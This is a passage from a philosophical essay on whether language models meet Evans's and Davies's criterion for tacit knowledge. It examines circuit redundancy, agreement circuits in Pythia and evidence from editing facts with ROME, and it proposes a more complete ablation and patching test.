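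Alternatives that can each produce the answer are a problem for the idea that a circuit explains a behavior. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with few connections in common can each reproduce the same behavior almost exactly. Large networks have so many combinations of connections that some will have nearly the same total effect, and if the model prefers its answer by a comfortable margin, small differences in that effect do not change the answer. Quine's problem therefore applies to circuits too. A circuit that reproduces the behavior fits it, as his two grammars fit the boys' English, but this doesn't show that the circuit guides the model.

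Standard methods for finding circuits also assume part of what Evans's demand is meant to test. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that these methods average over all the examples of a task and return one circuit, without checking whether the model handles the examples the same way. For the divided speaker, such a method would return D1 and D2 as a single circuit for "a". To tell her from the single-state speaker, one has to look for the common component sentence by sentence.

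*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes such a comparison. Circuits for individual examples of a task shared many components, and disabling the shared ones reduced accuracy more than disabling a random set of the same size, which is evidence against a separate mechanism for each example. But the circuits consisted largely of the same blocks of neurons, and components involved in nearly everything are more like a speaker's hearing than like her state for "a".

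### How networks handle agreement

Few of these experiments concern grammar. Mueller cites a 2022 paper by Mycal Tucker and colleagues as evidence that networks redundantly encode even abstract features such as agreement. But a network that encodes something twice may still have only one mechanism for it, because later layers may use only one of the copies. For example, researchers may be able to tell whether the subject is singular or plural from activity that has no effect on the verb.

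*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports experiments on a tiny two-layer transformer trained on sentences with a singular or plural subject and other nouns before the verb. The researchers could read grammatical structure from the transformer's activity even though it did not need that structure to choose the verb. They also trained it from several random starting points. In three of the resulting networks, blocking the link from subject to verb in the upper layer reduced accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing. In a fourth, blocking that link was not enough to do this, but blocking the links in both layers was.

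The fourth network is the closest example in grammar to a speaker with M1 and M2, and it learned from the same kind of sentences as the other three. Its lower layer can do at least part of the task without the upper one. Showing that the network has two sufficient mechanisms would also require evidence that the upper layer can do the task without the lower one.

In 2019 Yair Lakretz and colleagues studied recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, and distinguished units that carry grammatical number over short distances from units that carry it over long ones. These two mechanisms might duplicate each other or handle different sentences. If the short-range units handle "The key is" and the long-range units handle only sentences like "The key to the cabinets is", the network is a divided speaker. If the long-range units can handle both, it is more like the Dutch reader,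 who has a general route for plurals and also stores some common ones. Disabling the short-range units would show which is true, because the network would still get the short sentences right only in the second case.

At least one transformer uses a single mechanism for more than one rule. Javier Ferrando and Marta Costa-jussà found in 2024 that Gemma 2B handles subject-verb agreement in nearly the same way in English and Spanish, and represents the subject's number in a form that does not depend on the language. A philosopher who held that each rule has its own state would have to decide whether this model has one agreement rule or two.

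In the most detailed study of agreement, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed Pythia models through training and scored each group of components for necessity and sufficiency. Suppose that the margin is 3.5 for "The key to the cabinet" and −3.5 for "The keys to the cabinet". If replacing a head's output with its average lowers the first margin to 0.7, the head is 80% necessary, because 2.8 of the 3.5 points are gone. If replacing it with the head's output on the plural sentence lowers the first margin to −2.1, the head is 80% sufficient, because the margin has moved 5.6 of the 7 points between the two margins.

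These scores can help show whether a model has redundant mechanisms. If a model had two equally strong mechanisms for agreement and averaged their signals, switching one of them to the plural would move the margin only halfway, so neither would score much above 50% for sufficiency. A much higher score for one head would therefore be evidence against a second mechanism of similar strength. Yao and colleagues required only 50% on both scores when they counted the neurons in a circuit, so the model could also have other mechanisms.

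The larger model they studied, Pythia-1b, had learned agreement after about 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, when its accuracy was 99.0%. At the end of training, its accuracy was 94.8%. Two heads controlled agreement early on, but a third head later replaced them. By the end, 18 neurons and that one head carried most of the signal, and this circuit also worked for sentences with relative clauses and for text from Wikipedia. Many of the same neurons registered the subject's number early and late in training, although some of them changed which head they sent it to.

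The model resembles a speaker who keeps her detector for "a" but replaces the mechanism that takes her from "a" to John. No single head caused all the model's correct verb choices during training. If Evans's demand applied to particular responses throughout training, the model would fail it, even though its grasp of agreement hardly changed. The neurons are a better candidate for a lasting common cause, but registering that a subject is singular is only the first step in choosing a singular verb, as registering "a" is in understanding a sentence about John.

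## Whether language models have been shown to meet the criterion

Most of the researchers who found these circuits wanted to know how a model produces its answers, not whether it meets a definition of tacit knowledge. Davies asked that second question about neural networks around 1990 and concluded that descriptions of them as having tacit knowledge are only approximately true. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the philosopher Céline Budding argues that today's language models can meet the definition. Her main evidence comes from experiments in which researchers edited a fact a model had learned, and that evidence looks weaker once we allow for a second mechanism.

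### Davies's doubt about distributed networks

Budding sets out three conditions that Davies placed on tacit knowledge in a network. The first, semantic description, requires that the inputs and outputs stand for something, which is easy to grant when they are words. The second and most important, causal systematicity, requires that one component mediate all the steps from input to output that share a pattern. The third, syntactic structure, requires that all the inputs that fall under a rule share a physical property that determines what they cause, so that the system can send them to the same component. "Syntactic" refers here to that physical property, not to grammar. In the single-state speaker, the sound of "a" is the property that all ten sentences share.

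Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail the third condition. Such a network represents a thing by a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern shifts with the context. For example, the pattern for coffee may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If no pattern is common to every input about coffee, different inputs may engage different processes, so Davies saw no causal common factor. He could still allow that a rule approximately describes such a network, since the rule may predict nearly all the outputs even though no component corresponds to it exactly.

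The step from the third condition to the second is open to question. Suppose a network has three input units. "A cup of coffee" activates the first and second, "drinking coffee" the second and third, and "grinding coffee" the first and third. No unit is active for all three phrases. But a later unit that becomes active whenever at least two of the three are would respond to every phrase, and it could be a common cause of everything the network then does about coffee. Davies could reply that the phrases do share a property, activating at least two of the three units. That would save the third condition but make it trivial, since any inputs that engage one component share at least the property of engaging it. So knowing that a network's representations are distributed is not enough to tell whether it has a common cause for a rule. We have to look at how later units respond to those representations.

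Davies's verdict also groups distributed networks with look-up tables. A look-up table pairs each input with an output, and it fails the criterion because it has no component that serves all the cases of a rule. Unlike a table, though, a trained network can often handle inputs that were not in its training data. One response is to loosen causal systematicity by allowing one physical base to have several dispositions, as the same molecular structure makes a glass both fragile and transparent. The same weights (the adjustable strengths of a network's connections) could then be the base for what the network does with "coffee" and for what it does with "tea".

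This is the reverse of redundancy, where one disposition has two bases. If we allow both, there can be more states than axioms or fewer, and we learn little from Evans's count. A worse problem is that the complete set of weights is a base for everything the network does, so on a loose enough reading the network would tacitly know every rule it conforms to. The same problem arose when the list speaker's ten entries counted as one state. We could avoid it by requiring that someone could change the disposition for one rule without changing the others. Model editing tries to do this, so it is a natural place to look for evidence.

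### A weaker condition for transformers

Budding keeps Davies's first two conditions and weakens the third. A transformer's first layer, the embedding layer, turns each word into a vector, or list of numbers. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. Her version of the third condition requires only that inputs with similar meanings lie close together in the space of these vectors, not that they share an identical property. The network can then detect their similarity and process them in a similar way.

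In one respect she concedes more than she has to. The embedding layer gives "coffee" the same vector in every phrase (some models also add a marker of its position), and context affects it only in later layers. "Drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" therefore start out sharing an identical property, as Davies wanted. She needs the weaker condition when different words, such as "sofa" and "couch", should count as the same.

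Closeness between word vectors is a rough guide to whether a network processes two inputs in the same way. The vectors reflect the contexts in which words appear, and opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear in much the same contexts, as do "Paris" and "Rome". A network has to treat these words differently although their vectors are similar. Budding accepts that it is hard to confirm empirically that similar inputs take identical paths, and she relies on experiments that change a network's internals for indirect support.

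Nor would a shared property at the input be enough, since the list speaker who recognizes sentences by their letters has one too.

### How researchers edited a fact

Budding relies on experiments from a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They investigated where models that could complete sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" store such facts.

They first used a method called causal tracing:

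1. Corrupt the model's activity, so that it no longer answers "Paris".
2. Restore the original activity at one place after another.
3. Note where restoring it brings the right answer back.

This pointed to certain blocks of neurons in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues suggested that each block works like a memory that links keys to values. The key is the pattern that represents the Eiffel Tower, and the value is a pattern that carries what the model has learned about it, including its location.

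They then tested the idea by changing the memory. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), alters the weights of one block so that the key for the Eiffel Tower retrieves a new value, chosen to make the model answer "Rome". They measured generalization, which is whether the new answer also appears when the question is reworded, and specificity, which is whether unrelated answers stay the same. Both were high but imperfect. After another edit placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the model wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

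Budding reasons that if one component causes all of a network's answers about a fact, changing it should change all of those answers and no others. If the network had memorized each wording separately, changing one entry should affect only the answer to that wording. The edits roughly matched the first prediction, so she concludes that the edited block functions as a kind of causal common factor. She calls the evidence compelling but preliminary.

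### Control after an edit and causes before it

Her inference requires that the edit changed something that was already producing the model's answers. An electrician can wire a new switch into a room and use it to turn off the lights, but this doesn't show that the switch had kept them on. Similarly, an edit might put a new instruction into a block that had contributed nothing to the answer "Paris". The model would then answer "Rome" to every wording of the question, and the block would control all these answers even though it had not been the common cause of the original ones.

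Some of the generalization seen after a ROME edit comes from the way the edit works, and it would appear even in a model that had memorized the original wordings one by one. ROME applies the edit at the last word of the name, such as "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower". Models of this type read from left to right, so their activity at "Tower" cannot depend on later words. If two prompts both begin "The Eiffel Tower", the activity at "Tower" is identical in both, and the edit retrieves the same new value. Prompts that put different words before the name, such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to", are a better test, because the key still has to match when the activity at "Tower" is different.

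Now suppose that the edited block was only one source of the answer. Let M1 and M2 each add 2 points to the model's margin for "Paris" over "Rome".

| State of the model | M1 | M2 | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 2 | 2 | 4 | Paris |
| M1 disabled | 0 | 2 | 2 | Paris |
| M1 edited | −5 | 2 | −3 | Rome |
| M1 edited, then disabled | 0 | 2 | 2 | Paris |

Disabling M1 before the edit changes nothing, so by Budding's test the model seems to have no common factor. Editing M1 changes the answer in every wording, so by the same test M1 seems to be the common factor, and M2 goes undetected. The edit can hide M2 because the researchers choose M1's new value to make the model give the new answer, even if M1's effect must be larger to outweigh M2's. In ordinary revision, M1's update would reflect the change but not the strength of M2's opposing effect.

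The last row suggests a simple check, which is to disable the edited block after a successful edit and ask the question again. If the model answered "Paris", some other part of it must still carry the old fact. That result would not show whether the block had been one of two original sources or had only received a new instruction. But if the model could no longer say where the tower was, and still answered other questions, that would be good evidence that it had no other source for the fact.

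### One fact in many wordings

A further doubt would remain even if the edited block were the only source. The edit changes only answers that express the same fact, whereas Evans's rule covers ten different facts about John. Suppose each of the hundred sentences in his language had five paraphrases, for a total of six hundred sentences. The list speaker could then keep one entry for each truth condition and use it for six sentences. If someone edited her entry for "Fa", six answers would change and the other 594 would not. She would score perfectly on both generalization and specificity even though she knows only a list.

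Budding can reply that Davies defined causal systematicity relative to a pattern. Relative to the pattern formed by the six wordings, both the list speaker and the model have a causal common factor. This reply is right, and it gives a sense in which the model tacitly knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. But it gives no reason to credit the model with an axiom for "the Eiffel Tower", which would contribute to its answers about the tower's height and builder as well as its location. To test for that axiom, one would have to change what the name stands for and see whether all those answers changed together. Editing the model to place the tower in Rome doesn't test this, because the edit is meant to leave its answers about the tower's height unchanged.

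The Brandenburg Gate example goes a little further than a paraphrase, because the model combined the new location with something else it had learned about Berlin. This makes the stored fact less like Evans's states, which have one use each, and more like an ordinary belief. But the later steps would work the same way wherever the answer "Berlin" came from, so the example does not help show what caused the original answers.

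### Edits that work in the wrong place

In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues replicated the results and found that edits in other locations worked about as well as the original ones. They concluded that the place where causal tracing locates a fact is not always the best place to edit it. Budding discusses this finding as a reason for caution, since tracing may therefore not reliably locate the causal common factors.

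The finding may seem to show that the fact has several copies, but it is compatible with at least three arrangements:

- The model keeps the fact in several layers, and an edit to any one of them overpowers the others.
- It keeps the fact in one layer, and a strong enough signal from another layer overrides it.
- The fact depends on small contributions from many layers, and an edit anywhere can outweigh their total.

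All three predict that edits will work in many places, so Hase and colleagues' result doesn't establish redundancy. But it does show that we can't conclude that an answer comes from some point in the network just because we can change it there, and Budding's argument depends on that inference.

Causal tracing is better evidence about the original cause, because it restores activity that the model itself produced. But it shows only that the restored activity is enough to recover the answer, so if M1 and M2 each hold the fact, restoring either one will recover it. Success on one prompt also does not show that the model uses the same place for every wording.

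Budding notes that several layers of a network often perform a similar task, so tacit knowledge might extend over several layers and tracing might find only part of the common factor. Each of these layers could be enough by itself, or they could all have to work together. There are also intermediate cases, in which no layer is enough alone but the model can do without any one of them. Suppose four layers each add 1 point for "Paris" and the rest of the model subtracts 2.5, leaving a margin of 1.5. If one layer fails, the margin is 0.5 and the answer is still "Paris", but if two fail, the margin is −0.5 and the answer is wrong.

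So none of the four layers resembles M1 or a necessary part of S. On the 2015 version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, any two of them form a cause, so each layer is part of one. The proposal to count M1 and M2 as one state extends quite easily to this case. The state is having at least three of the four layers in working order, which is both sufficient and necessary for the answer. If the same four layers serve every instance of the rule, this state does what S does, but if different sets of layers serve different instances, the model is closer to the list speaker. Deciding between these possibilities requires finding out which layers serve which instances, and an average over many prompts would not show that.

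Distributed networks also produce the opposite problem, which Budding discusses. One unit may take part in many unrelated processes, so an edit aimed at one fact may damage others. This sharing could explain imperfect specificity. Imperfect generalization could mean that the edit was badly aimed, or that a second mechanism still gives the old answer for some wordings. The two scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

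### What a sufficient test would add

A better experiment would start with a rule that has many instances. Suppose there are ten, and a researcher suspects two components, X and Y. She disables X in all ten, then X and Y together. Next she takes a run in which neither is active and inserts X's normal activity alone, then Y's alone. Because Y may be a backup that is normally idle, she also inserts the activity Y shows when X is disabled. The table gives the number of correct answers lost or restored.

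| What X and Y are | Lost without X | Lost without both | Restored by X | Restored by Y, from a normal run | Restored by Y, from a run without X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is the only mechanism; Y is irrelevant | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Two parts that must work together | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two full mechanisms, both active | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| X with a full backup, Y | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
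| X with a backup for five cases, Y | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| X for five cases, Y for the other five | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Disabling only X, or X and Y together, does not distinguish the last two rows. In both, the model loses five answers without X and all ten without both, yet X is a common cause of all ten answers only in the first of these rows. Disabling Y alone would tell them apart, because the model would lose no answers in the first and five in the second. Inserting X's activity also tells them apart, because it restores all ten answers in the first and only five in the second. The count must cover all ten instances, since inserting X restores the answer in both systems on any instance that X handles in both.

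These results assume clean mechanisms and perfect backups. Real models will give intermediate numbers, and components that simply suppress the answer less when X is missing will look like weak backups. The inserted activity should come from the model's own runs, at its usual strength, because an optimized edit can make almost any part of the model appear to have a large effect.

The researcher also has to check that X carries the right information. Like Davies, Budding doesn't require a common factor itself to have a meaning. But Davies's reply to the nutrient case requires a structure that responds to information, and the twelve neurons that Yavuz found behind the questions about capital cities show that a common factor can fail to carry the right information. So the researcher should also replace X's activity with its activity from a run about Harry. If X links "a" to John, all ten answers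 should now be about Harry, while the model should still repeat the name "a" correctly.

What a researcher needs to show depends on what Evans required. If he required at least one common cause, it is enough to show that X is normally active, can produce all ten answers and carries the right information, even if Y could do the same. To show that there is exactly one mechanism, or that having at least one of the two is necessary, she needs to disable X and Y together. Joint tests also matter before anyone concludes that a model lacks a common cause.

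By this standard, the editing experiments don't settle whether the model met even the weaker requirement. Budding notes that the experiments used an early model, GPT-J, and that newer ones might differ. She finds it reasonable to assume that newer models also have tacit knowledge, given how much better they perform. But we would also expect a model with a longer list to perform better.

Subject-verb agreement may be a better test case than facts about landmarks. The sentences share only grammatical number and differ in almost all their words, so success on new ones is harder to explain as retrieval of one stored item. Yao and colleagues came close to the first steps of the test in Pythia-1b by scoring components for both necessity and sufficiency. The remaining steps are to disable the whole circuit they found, look for anything that can still choose the right verb, and record which sentences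 it gets right.
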